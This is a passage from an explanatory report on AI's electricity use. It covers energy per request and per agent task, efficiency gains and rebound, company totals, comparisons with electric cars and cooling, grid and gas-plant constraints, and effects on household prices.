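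The scale-up multiplies 348 Wh by Google's 13.7 billion searches a day and divides by 24 hours. This treats every search, including those for an address or a football score, as a research task that keeps eight chips busy for 12 minutes. It also assumes the chips work on one question at a time, as they did in the test. Commercial data centres run many requests together, which is much more efficient. When the KAIST group did this with a simpler agent on the small model, the system answered 25 times as many Wikipedia questions per second and six times as many shopping queries. Energy per question would fall by less than that, because busier chips draw more power.

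Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) found in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that prominent estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. If the same factors apply to the KAIST group's estimate, its 199 gigawatts would fall to between 10 and 50. But the KAIST group points out that it counted only the graphics chips, leaving out other equipment and cooling, and that commercial models are larger than the ones it tested. Both differences would push the figure back up.

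Even 10 gigawatts would be a very large amount, given that AI-focused data centres drew about 18 gigawatts on average in 2025 for all purposes. The study is therefore a poor guide to what agents use now, but it makes a reasonable case that running a demanding agent for every web search would require an enormous expansion of the power supply.

### How unequal users are

No AI company has published how its electricity use divides between light and heavy users. The averages of 26 or 34 messages a week don't show this split, since a joke and a day-long coding task each count as one message. Garland and Heneghan draw one average number of messages for a whole university, so they don't model differences between individuals either.

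The available estimates suggest that electricity use differs greatly between users. Hausfather's AI use would take about 1.1 MWh a year, so 16 people like him would use as much electricity for AI as the modelled university of 20,000 students. Garland and Heneghan's model could hardly produce such users, because it rejects any request longer than 128,000 tokens and the average call in Hausfather's logs processed well over 200,000.

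In Bahi's example profiles, someone who sends five short messages a day uses 1.7 Wh. Twenty short messages and three reasoning answers use 21 Wh, and twenty short messages and ten agent tasks use 1,510 Wh. If ten out of 1,000 users followed the profile with agents and the other 990 sent five short messages a day, the ten would use 90% of the electricity. If the 990 followed the 21 Wh profile instead, the ten would still use about 42%. The true proportions are unknown, but a small minority of users could easily account for much of the total.

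If ten million people used agents as much as Hausfather does, they would consume about 11 TWh a year at the central estimate of 3.0 kWh each a day, or 7% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. At the upper bound of 5.9 kWh a day, they would consume 21.5 TWh, or 14%. By Bahi's figures, a billion people who each sent 20 short messages and three reasoning requests a day would consume 7.7 TWh a year, less than the ten million agent users at the central estimate.

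Hausfather thinks that software engineers, researchers and data analysts probably use AI far more than the average user now, but expects use to grow as such tools become normal. Bahi calculates that a billion people with the heaviest of the three profiles would use 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as the 565 TWh that the research firm Gartner expects all the world's data centres to use in 2026. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast. Agent tasks would account for more than 99% of the 550 TWh, even though the billion people would also send 20 billion short messages a day.

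## Why total use rises while each request needs less energy

Bahi, in arriving at 550 TWh, and Garland and Heneghan, in their scenario for 2030, assume that a given task will keep using as much energy as it does now. In recent years the energy needed for a given task has fallen very quickly, yet total consumption has kept rising. Total energy is the number of tasks times the energy per task, so it rises whenever the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the energy per task shrinks.

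### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for an AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year in recent years, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Google reports an even steeper, 33-fold drop for the median Gemini text request, from 7.91 Wh in May 2024 to 0.24 Wh a year later (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*).

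Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping the machines busier. Multiplied together, these account for nearly all of the 33. The main techniques are as follows:

- A *mixture of experts* is a model divided into parts, only a few of which work on any one request. Google's team says this can cut computation by a factor of 10 to 100.
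- In *distillation*, a large model trains a smaller one, which then answers most users.
- In *batching*, a chip works on many requests at once, so it fetches the model's numbers from memory once for all of them. Smaller models allow larger batches.
- In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than writing them one by one.
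- Higher *utilisation* means that fewer chips sit idle. Google moves models between machines as demand shifts during the day.

Chips improve more slowly. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full IEA report behind the tenfold figure, Spencer and Singh (2026) find that leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more work per watt each year over the past decade, though the gains are gradually slowing. They also cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Together, these two trends cut the energy needed for that performance about fourfold a year. For a tenfold cut, companies would need another factor of about 2.5 from the way they run their models.

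Google's 33-fold drop is a real saving, but it is probably not typical and may be hard to repeat. Its starting point of 7.91 Wh was more than twice de Vries's 2023 estimate for ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing an unusually wasteful system. The figure is also for the median request, so it falls sharply if Google moves most users to a smaller model, even if no model becomes more efficient. Google cautions that the figure could change as it adds new models and as people use chatbots differently.

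### How much more work data centres do

If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, those data centres did 15 times as many tasks as the year before (1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15).

This is only a rough figure, mainly because people are giving AI heavier tasks. Suppose a data centre answers 100 simple requests at 1 Wh each. A year later, a simple request uses 0.1 Wh, and the data centre's total has risen from 100 to 150 Wh. It could be answering 1,500 simple requests, fifteen times as many as before. It could also be answering 500 simple requests, which use 50 Wh, and running ten agent tasks at 10 Wh each. In that case, the number of tasks has risen only about fivefold, and the average energy per task has fallen from 1 Wh to 0.29 Wh. The fifteenfold increase is therefore growth in the amount of work, measured in simple requests, rather than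 in the number of tasks people gave the AI.

Heavier tasks can cancel years of efficiency gains. Spencer and Singh's indicative figures for one open model range from 0.05 Wh for a plain text answer to 50 Wh for an agent task with reasoning, counting only the energy used by the graphics chips. Energy per task would have to fall tenfold each year for three years before the agent task used as little as the plain answer does now.

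The calculation also applies the tenfold figure to everything that AI-focused data centres do, including training models and recommending posts, where efficiency may have improved at a different rate. The IEA has no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI, but it notes that the major model providers reported that their active users tripled in a year and their revenue grew fivefold. If the work did grow fifteenfold, it grew much faster than the number of users, which would be consistent with people using AI more often and for harder tasks.

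### Electricity use at Google and Microsoft

Company totals show that efficiency gains per request have done little to limit overall consumption. The Google figures below come from TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* and, for 2025, from S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). The Microsoft figures come from the company's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and cover financial years ending in June.

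| Electricity use (TWh) | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Increase since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | 14.4 | 30.8 | 42 | 2.9 times |
| Microsoft, whole company | 10.8 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 3.4 times |

Growth in electricity use at Google's data centres has sped up, from 17% in 2023 to 27% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. The 33-fold drop in energy per request happened in the middle of this period. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) describes the 2025 rise as the largest in the company's history.

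Typical chatbot requests can't account for the increase. Google's data centres used about 11 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. Gemini requests at 0.24 Wh each would use that much only if there were almost 130 billion more of them a day, about 40 times Drobnjak's estimate of all daily ChatGPT requests. The 33-fold gain applies to a kind of work that uses little of Google's electricity, so even a further gain of the same size would barely affect the total. Heavier requests, training, cloud customers and Google's other services must account for nearly all of the growth. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. Spencer and Singh point out that no company that has published energy figures per request has given a comparable breakdown of how it will use its planned capacity.

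Microsoft's electricity use has also grown faster than its sales. The company used 75 megawatt-hours (MWh) for every million dollars of revenue in its 2020 financial year and 131 MWh in 2025. Microsoft now earns more of its money from renting out computing and less from selling software that runs on customers' machines, so the increase doesn't mean that its computers became less efficient. This shift also means that company totals overstate the growth in the world's consumption. When a firm shuts down its own servers and rents Microsoft's, some of its electricity use is counted in Microsoft's total instead.

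### Rebound

*Rebound* is the rise in use that follows when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. If energy per task falls to a tenth and people respond by running six times as many tasks, total energy use falls by 40%, instead of the 90% it would have fallen without the rebound. If they run 15 times as many, total energy use rises by 50%. Economists call such an overall rise the *Jevons paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use.

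Spencer and Singh think the paradox applies to AI because efficiency gains make AI tools cheaper, more capable and more accessible, so more people use them. Hausfather's coding agents, for example, used about 3 kWh a day. If every token had needed ten times as much energy, they would have used as much electricity as an average American household, and few people would run such agents at ten times the cost.

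Chip time is probably the saving that matters most to companies. According to Spencer and Singh, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 to build and equip for each kilowatt of capacity. Using one kilowatt continuously for a year takes 8,760 kWh, which costs less than $900 at 10 cents per kWh. Halving the computation for a task therefore frees expensive equipment as well as saving a little on electricity. Since AI chips are scarce, the company has a strong incentive to use the freed chips for other tasks, so they continue to draw power.

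Much of the recent growth could not have happened without efficiency gains. AI-focused data centres used about 103 TWh in 2024. Doing 15 times as much work at that year's energy per task would have taken about 1,550 TWh, more than three times what all data centres used in 2025. Nobody could have built the power supply for that in a year.

It is harder to show a Jevons paradox, in which efficiency gains raise total electricity use, because nobody can observe how much electricity AI would have used without those gains. Better models would have attracted users even if they had been no cheaper to run, and companies are also building for demand they expect later. Five technology companies alone invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres.

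The same problem affects claims about how much efficiency has saved. Brandt says that Google's carbon footprint in 2025 would have been five times larger without more efficient hardware and software and purchases of clean energy. This comparison overstates the saving if it assumes that Google would have done the same amount of computing anyway, since some of that computing happened only because it had become cheap.

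More use isn't necessarily wasteful. Masley argues that computing is so efficient and useful that it is often the last place to cut for the sake of the climate. On this view, if people use more AI because it has become cheaper, and the results are worth more to them than the cost of the electricity and the damage from pollution, the growth is a benefit. But growth alone doesn't prove that the extra uses are worthwhile, since many chatbots are free and electricity prices often leave out the damage done by emissions.

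### The years when total use barely grew

Demand for computing can grow much faster than the electricity it uses. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues measured data centres' work in *compute instances*, which are virtual computers, several of which can share one physical server. There were 6.5 times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, but data centres' electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, according to Koomey's summary, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Energy per instance therefore fell about sixfold. A forecast for 2018 that assumed it would stay at its 2010 level would have been about 1,260 TWh.

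Three changes kept consumption down. Equipment improved, and a typical server came to use a quarter as much electricity per computation, according to a passage from the study quoted by IFLScience. Operators also ran more virtual computers on each physical server, so fewer servers stood nearly idle. And work moved from small server rooms to very large data centres, which use much less energy for cooling.

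The 6% comes from one research group's model, and estimates for this period vary widely. *How much energy do data centers use?* gives 2020 figures of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann, whose group has the only other global model the paper describes as credible. The higher figure makes the flat trend less certain, although a higher level in one year doesn't show that consumption was growing faster.

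Total energy use stayed nearly flat between 2010 and 2018 because the number of compute instances grew by about 26% a year while energy per instance fell by about 20% a year. The efficiency of AI chips now improves faster than that, even before counting gains in software, but total energy use has risen because the amount of AI work has grown faster still.

Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. A company can move its work out of an inefficient server room only once. Even if Google eliminated its 9% overhead for cooling and the like, its data centres' consumption would fall by only about 8%. Older sites could save more, but Spencer and Singh expect replacing them to take years.

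AI also requires equipment that draws far more power. A rack of Nvidia's current AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts, up from about 13 in the 2020 generation. Each new rack does much more work, but companies are largely installing them in addition to their ordinary servers. The IEA projects that total consumption will rise even with substantial further efficiency gains.

Growth had resumed at some companies before chatbots became popular. Microsoft's electricity use rose by 69% between its 2020 and 2022 financial years, and the 2022 year ended five months before ChatGPT launched. Other computing is also still adding to the total, although the IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres accounted for almost three-quarters of the roughly 70 TWh increase in 2025. Electricity use at all other data centres rose by about 6% that year, as large a percentage increase as the whole sector had between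 2010 and 2018.

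## AI compared with electric cars, heating, cooling and industry

According to the IEA, the world's electricity demand grew by about 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that, or a little under 9%. Transport accounted for over 10%, up from an average of 4% over the previous decade, as more people switched to electric vehicles. Buildings accounted for nearly 45%, or about 36% without data centres, which the IEA counts in that category along with homes, shops and offices. Industry was the second-largest contributor, after buildings.

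Electricity demand from electric vehicles also grew faster in percentage terms, by 38% compared with 17% for data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Demand from AI-focused data centres grew faster still, by 50% from a base of about 103 TWh.

Weather and industrial activity can affect demand growth from one year to the next more than any of these. World demand grew by over 300 TWh less in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because several regions had milder weather and industry was weaker. That difference is more than four times the demand that data centres added.

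Published shares of world electricity vary partly because some writers divide by the electricity that power stations generate and others by what customers consume. Consumption is lower because power stations use some of their own output and power lines lose some. Data centres' 485 TWh is 1.5% of the 31,800 TWh that Our World in Data gives for generation in 2025, but 1.7% of the 28,200 TWh that the IEA gives for consumption. The world shares below use consumption, which is the better basis for comparing data centres with cars and air conditioners because the figures for all of them describe what customers use. AI-focused data centres used 0.55% of the world's electricity in 2025 on that basis. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) has since raised the 2025 total to 28,600 TWh, which barely changes these shares.

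### Expected growth to 2030

The IEA expects world electricity consumption to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, an increase of 5,400 TWh in five years. In its central projection, data centres' consumption rises from 485 to about 950 TWh. That would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.7% to 2.8%.

| Use of electricity | Expected growth, 2025 to 2030 | Share of world growth |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including data centres | About 2,650 TWh | 49% |
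| – Cooling and heat pumps | Roughly 800 TWh | About 15% |
| – All data centres | About 465 TWh | 8.6% |
| – AI-focused data centres only | About 310 TWh | 5.7% |
| Transport | Over 540 TWh | Over 10% |
| Industry, farming and other uses | Up to about 2,200 TWh | Up to about 40% |

The 800 TWh for cooling and heat pumps is approximate. The IEA expects cooling, heat pumps and data centres together to make up almost half of the growth in buildings' electricity demand, and the 800 TWh is what remains after subtracting data centres. The last row is also a remainder, mostly from industry.

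According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, world demand grows by almost 1,000 TWh a year until 2035 in the scenario based on governments' stated policies. Industry accounts for 30% of this growth, followed closely by appliances and cooling, while data centres account for less than 10%. At that rate, industry would add as much demand in under two years as data centres are expected to add in five.

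The 2026 edition came out in November. In *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Simon Evans (2026) reports that its main scenarios changed little, despite the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The new edition gives more prominence to cooling. It projects that demand for cooling will overtake demand for heating in 2026 and account for 40% of the growth in *useful energy* over the next decade. Useful energy is what people get out of a machine, such as the heat removed from a room, rather than the electricity or fuel they put in. An air conditioner removes several units of heat for each unit of electricity, so cooling's share of electricity growth will be well below 40%, though probably still larger than that of data centres.

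### How far the forecasts could be wrong

In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA (2026) sets out four cases for data centres. The 950 TWh comes from the Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and manufacturers resolve the shortages of chips and electrical equipment. In the Headwinds Case, AI earns less than investors hoped, and local opposition and power shortages delay construction. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case, but meeting it takes less electricity. The 2025 edition of this analysis gave a range of roughly 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035. The IEA now thinks that growth after 2030 could be higher than it had assumed.

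Even in the 2025 edition's high scenario, the Lift-Off Case, data centres would not be the main source of growth in world electricity demand this decade. Their consumption triples in that scenario, to about 1,250 TWh by 2030. If all other demand grew as expected, data centres would account for about 13% of the increase from 2025.

Supply limits make a much higher figure for 2030 unlikely. The IEA bases its projection on how many servers manufacturers will ship. Analysts it cites estimate that factories can make enough high-speed memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until 2027, and the IEA already assumes about 20 gigawatts a year by 2030 in its Base Case. Financing is the main reason the figure could be lower. The largest technology companies' planned construction in 2026 will use almost all the cash their businesses generate, and they increasingly borrow to pay for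 it.

Forecasts for the United States vary more. In July 2026, Inside Climate News reported that the research firm BloombergNEF had raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 to 194 gigawatts, 83% above its estimate six months earlier. Data centres would then use about 20% of the country's electricity. According to the article, such forecasts defy common sense because there is little evidence that AI developers have profitable businesses, and nearly every major project faces local opposition.

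Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst known for his work on efficiency, disputes the forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025). He recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Many officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Lovins expects a similar bubble now, because future demand depends on several uncertain factors multiplied together, including how many people will pay for AI and how quickly it becomes more efficient.

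Lovins and the IEA hardly disagree about global growth in electricity demand. Lovins expected data centres to account for 5% to 10% of it to 2030, and the IEA's figure is within that range. The dispute is about the United States, where Lovins thought a quarter of the growth was plausible and forecasts of half or more were too high. Data centres accounted for about half of American growth in 2025. One year isn't enough to judge a forecast for a decade, but Lovins's statement in May 2025 that AI's effect on American demand was barely detectable is now out of date. The warning about overbuilding is stronger, because companies finance power plants years before they know whether they will have the customers.

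In Texas, the queue of large new electricity users applying for grid connections, about three-quarters of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. If everything in the queue ran constantly at full power, it would use about 2,000 TWh a year, four times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA expects developers to build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects.

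### Why the United States is different

The ranking of AI against other uses changes a great deal from one region to another.

| Region | Expected growth, 2025 to 2030 | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 420 TWh | Data centres about half, or some 210 TWh |
| European Union | About 300 TWh | Electric vehicles over 100 TWh, industry about 50 TWh |
| China | About 2,600 TWh | Industry, which made up half of the growth in the past five years |
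| India | Over 570 TWh | Industry about a third, cooling over a fifth |

The IEA expects most of the growth in demand from buildings in the European Union to come from cooling, heat pumps and commercial premises, with data centres adding what it calls a sizeable share. In the United States, it expects data centres to add about as much as everything else combined.

Data centres account for such a large share of growth in American electricity demand partly because the United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity, and partly because its other demand has grown slowly. Demand in advanced economies as a whole was stagnant for 15 years. The same growth in data centres would be a smaller share of the increase in China, where total demand is set to rise by an average of about 520 TWh a year, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

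Outside the United States, data centres account for only about 5% of expected growth in electricity demand, or roughly 255 of 5,000 TWh. But an earlier IEA analysis expected them to account for more than half of the growth in Japan to 2030 and as much as a fifth in Malaysia.

The claim that AI is the main reason electricity demand is rising is roughly true of the United States but wrong for the world as a whole. In Europe, a better explanation would start with cars and buildings.

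### Replacing fuel and adding demand

Comparing uses of electricity in terawatt-hours doesn't show whether the electricity replaces another fuel. An electric car uses electricity instead of petrol, and a heat pump usually replaces a gas or oil boiler, so both increase electricity demand but reduce fuel use. Most AI use replaces no fuel, so its electricity adds to the world's energy use.

Suppose, for example, that someone drives 15,000 kilometres a year, and an electric car needs 0.2 kWh per kilometre, including charging losses. A comparable petrol car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres, and each litre releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide. Suppose also that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity releases 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide, which is typical of a grid with a mix of fossil and low-carbon power.

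1. The electric car uses 15,000 × 0.2 = 3,000 kWh a year, which causes 1,200 kg of emissions.
2. The petrol car would have burned 1,050 litres, which would have released about 2,400 kg.
3. Switching to the electric car therefore cuts emissions by about 1,200 kg a year.

A light AI user might send 20 short requests a day, each using 0.34 Wh by Altman's figure. Hausfather, a heavy user, ran coding agents that used about 3 kWh a day.

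| | Electricity used in a year | Petrol avoided | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | 3,000 kWh | 1,050 litres | About 1,200 kg less |
| Light AI user | 2.5 kWh | None | About 1 kg more |
| Heavy AI user | 1,100 kWh | None | About 440 kg more |

The electric car uses as much electricity as 1,200 light AI users. The heavy user needs more than a third as much as the car, or over 70% at the upper end of Hausfather's range. Of the three, only the car reduces emissions. AI's electricity use is comparable to that of a major household purchase for someone who runs coding agents all day, but not for someone who asks a chatbot about recipes.

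The example leaves out emissions from making the car, its battery and the AI chips. The result also depends on the grid. The electric car saves nothing if each kilowatt-hour releases 0.8 kg, which happens only where most of the power comes from coal. On a clean grid that releases 0.1 kg, the car cuts emissions by 2,100 kg and the heavy AI user adds only 110 kg. Cleaner electricity lowers emissions from both, which is one reason to worry more about how countries generate power than about which new uses they allow.

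AI can replace fuel in particular cases. The heavy user's agents would offset their own emissions if their work replaced about 2,700 kilometres of driving, which would save about 190 litres of petrol. Some uses may well do this, but it is not a safe assumption about AI in general.

Like AI, cooling and much of industry add to electricity demand without replacing fuel. A family's first air conditioner doesn't replace a machine that burned fuel, and neither does a new factory that makes goods nobody made before. Additions like these probably account for most of the world's expected growth in electricity use. Electric cars and heat pumps are different because they replace machines that burn fuel. People may still value cooling and AI differently, since cooling protects lives in a heatwave.

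AI also affects energy use indirectly, and these effects could be larger than the electricity it consumes. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as controlling industrial processes more precisely, could save 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% by then. Both estimates cover all kinds of energy, including fuel. Lovins adds that AI helps companies find and extract oil and gas more cheaply, which could raise energy use further. It is too uncertain whether the savings or the increases will be greater, and a person who chats with an AI model contributes little to either.

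### Whether AI holds back electrification

AI could slow the switch to electric cars and heating by taking equipment and grid connections they need, even if it uses less electricity than they do. Developers can build a data centre in one to two years. According to the IEA, getting a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, a transformer two to three years and a gas turbine about five.

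In Alberta, Canada, data centre developers applied for 16 gigawatts of grid connections, more than the province's entire peak demand. The grid operator temporarily limited these connections to 1.2 gigawatts to keep the system reliable. Engineers have to study each application, so when there are many, a manufacturer that wants to replace gas furnaces with electric ones may wait behind data centres that nobody will ever build. Charging stations for lorries and buses could face the same delay. A household that buys an electric car or a heat pump is less likely to be delayed, because it can often use its existing connection.

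Data centres seem to be a minor cause of the worldwide shortage of gas turbines, even though the shortage looks like the clearest evidence against AI. Turbine orders in 2025 were the second highest on record. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of them, and in most other countries data centres have contributed little to the growth in electricity demand, with Ireland and Malaysia among the exceptions. American customers ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines. About a tenth of that was to power data centres directly, and another 24 gigawatts went to states where data centres already use a lot of electricity or are growing quickly. Data centres accounted for about 4% of world orders if none of those 24 gigawatts was due to them, and a little over 20% if all of it was. The actual share is somewhere in between, because those states also need electricity for new factories and growing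 populations.

Worldwide, electrification hasn't visibly slowed. Electric vehicles' power use grew by 38% in the same year that AI-focused data centres grew by half. The IEA expects electricity's share of final energy consumption to rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030. The Hormuz crisis has also given countries that import oil and gas a strong reason to switch to electricity, and the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, told Evans that it was "turbocharging" electrification. The switch might have gone faster without AI, but the rapid growth in the number of electric cars suggests that data centres aren't a serious obstacle everywhere.

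Full electrification would also need far more electricity than AI. In *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*, Das (2026) reports an IEA finding that technologies that already make economic sense could raise electricity's share of final energy use from 23% to about 35% in under a decade. If total energy use stayed the same, that would take roughly 14,000 TWh more electricity a year, about half of what the world uses now. The real amount would be lower, because electric machines waste less energy than those they replace. Even so, a grid that can't supply another 465 TWh for data centres could hardly supply electric cars and heating for everyone.

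### Clean power and gas plants

Data centres can help to build that larger supply. Technology companies often sign *power purchase agreements*, contracts in which a customer promises to buy electricity from a particular plant for many years. A developer can use that promise to borrow money for a wind or solar farm. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025, and data centres' contracts that year covered more than 40 TWh, according to the IEA. The companies also support nuclear projects, including the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, planned for 2027. They have announced plans for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, a new, smaller type of nuclear plant, but the first will not run until around 2030.

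Under these contracts, a company can buy enough solar electricity to match a data centre's consumption over a year while the data centre still draws on gas or coal at night. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with clean power hour by hour by 2030, which usually requires batteries or sources that run around the clock. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of hours at about the same cost as yearly matching, but that covering the remaining hours is expensive.

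The companies also have a modest influence on world supply. The IEA reports that solar generation grew by about 600 TWh in 2025, 15 times the amount in that year's data centre contracts, and some of the contracted plants would have found other buyers. Lovins points out that lower demand from AI would leave more renewable power to displace fossil fuels. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI's growth is harmless because renewables are growing faster. Coal and gas plants could have run less in 2025 if data centres had not added 70 TWh of demand.

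The IEA expects power stations to generate just over 1,000 TWh a year for data centres by 2030. It expects renewables to provide about 360 TWh, gas 340 TWh, nuclear power nearly 120 TWh, and coal about a fifth of the total, mainly in China. Gas generation for data centres will have more than doubled by then, according to the forecast. The IEA also expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of all emissions from electricity generation.

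Some American developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. In *AI*, an article for the energy news site Canary Media, Lovins and Locke report that the capacity of gas plants planned specifically for American data centres rose from 4 gigawatts at the start of 2024 to over 100 gigawatts. Most of these plants are still only plans. The IEA used satellite images to check 63 planned sites with a capacity of 50 gigawatts. In February 2026, construction had not started on three-quarters of that capacity, and only about 5% was complete, the same as a year before. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be in use by 2030.

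Cost explains much of the gap between plans and construction. Gas turbines are out of service for 5% to 15% of the year, and a data centre can tolerate only minutes without power. A data centre that needs 1 gigawatt must therefore install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, some of which are idle most of the time. Electricity from less reliable turbines costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, on-site power would cost $190 to $300, compared with an average industrial price of about $150.

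Developers who build such plants anyway are paying to get power sooner. The largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own generation is in Tennessee. It started with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines and reduced that capacity once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection. If others do the same, on-site gas will often be temporary. But the turbines last a long time, and their owners have an incentive to keep using them or sell them to someone who will.

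### Local concentration

The world share is 1.7%, but shares vary widely by place. Data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. AI-focused data centres alone probably use about 2% of American electricity. In *AI Electricity Use*, the economist John Quiggin estimates the generative AI industry's share at about 1% in 2025, rising to about 2% by 2030. He calculates that only four or five large power stations could supply an extra 1% of American demand, and concludes that the country as a whole could manage it easily. He attributes the problems to building data centres close together and passing their costs on to existing customers.

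Data centres cluster because each one benefits from what others have attracted, such as fast fibre-optic cables and skilled workers. Many also need to be near the people and businesses they serve. So far, most of the largest AI sites are also near cities, although training a model doesn't require being close to users and could be done in remote areas with plenty of power. The IEA examined 21 very large AI data centres under construction in the United States and found 19 within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. When complete, each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households, often far more than the nearby city.

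New construction will cluster data centres further. The IEA defines a cluster as data centres with a combined capacity of at least 500 megawatts within 100 kilometres. About 60% of world capacity is in clusters now, and this would rise to more than 70% if companies built everything they have announced. In Virginia, nearly all planned projects are in or beside the existing cluster in the north of the state. In Texas, companies will instead develop new clusters around cities such as Dallas and San Antonio.

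Electricity grids are regional, so spare power in one place often can't be used in another. A country can have enough power stations in total while the lines into one county are full. Koomey's report with the Bipartisan Policy Center, *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, finds that national and regional demand are following different trends. The load on a local grid can depend more on where AI requests are processed than on how many requests local residents send. Data centers in Dublin and northern Virginia, for example, serve users in many other places.

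### Household electricity prices

New demand can raise or lower household electricity prices, depending on whether the grid has enough spare capacity. Much of an electricity bill pays for power stations and lines that cost about the same however much electricity people use. Suppose these cost a region $1 billion a year and customers use 10 TWh a year, so the price of each kilowatt-hour includes 10 cents of fixed costs. A new data centre then uses another 2 TWh a year.

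- If existing plants and lines can supply it, 12 TWh share the same $1 billion, and fixed costs fall to 8.3 cents per kWh.
- If it needs new plants and lines costing $400 million a year, and everyone shares the bill, fixed costs rise to 11.7 cents.
- If the utility builds the new equipment and the data centre never opens, the original customers pay 14 cents.

Data centres run day and night, so they use equipment that would otherwise be idle part of the time. The IEA compares this to a busy air route, where full planes let an airline charge less for each ticket. But data centres are also large, quick to build and concentrated in a few places, so they are more likely than most customers to require new power plants and lines. The IEA concludes that they don't necessarily raise electricity prices but could in some areas if regulators fail to prepare.

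The most specific estimate comes from an independent study for the state of Virginia, cited by Lovins, which found that the growth of data centres could raise a typical household's bill by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, before inflation. That would be about $170 to $440 a year, even for a household that never uses AI. The projection depends on how much the industry grows and how regulators divide the costs. Lovins also mentions a proposed increase of 15%, or $22 a month on average, for which the official reasons were unrelated to data centres. Cases like this make it hard to tell how much of a bill is due to AI.

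Fuel prices and weather often affect power prices more than data centres do. In the second quarter of 2026, average wholesale prices, which electricity suppliers pay generators, were over 30% higher than a year before in the European Union and Japan, because the Hormuz crisis had made imported gas more expensive. In the United States, where data centres were leading the growth in demand, wholesale prices were largely unchanged, according to the IEA. This is evidence against the idea that AI is driving up power prices across the whole country. Households in Virginia may still be affected, because a national average doesn't show local shortages and wholesale prices exclude most of the cost of new power lines.

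Utilities and regulators decide who bears the costs. Lovins says Colorado's biggest utility offers data centres a discount of 3 cents per kWh for ten years, which other customers make up for. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a campaign group, says data centres account for 80% of the sales growth that Georgia's main utility, Georgia Power, projects to 2028. The state has approved about $3 billion of new fossil-fuel plants to meet this demand, although five technology companies had challenged the projections in 2024. If the companies were right and the demand does not appear, households could end up paying for the plants, as in the 14-cent case above.

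The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) warns that forecasts that are too high burden customers with unnecessary investment, while forecasts that are too low can lead to blackouts. Lovins proposes that regulators make developers guarantee their future electricity payments with bonds or insurance. This would give companies that are merely reserving a place in the queue a reason to withdraw, while those that expect to use the power would lose little by agreeing. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is short of it, which would also reduce the need for new plants.

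## Whether a small personal share stays small when everyone is counted

In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley responds to the claim that small things add up. He points out that counting everyone also multiplies all their other emissions. If an activity causes 1 of the 100 units that one person emits, it causes 4 of the 400 units that four such people emit, which is still 1%. By this reasoning, an activity that makes up a ten-thousandth of each person's emissions is also a ten-thousandth of the world's, so giving it up is no more promising as a way to cut the world's emissions than as a way to cut one person's.

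### MacKay's phone chargers

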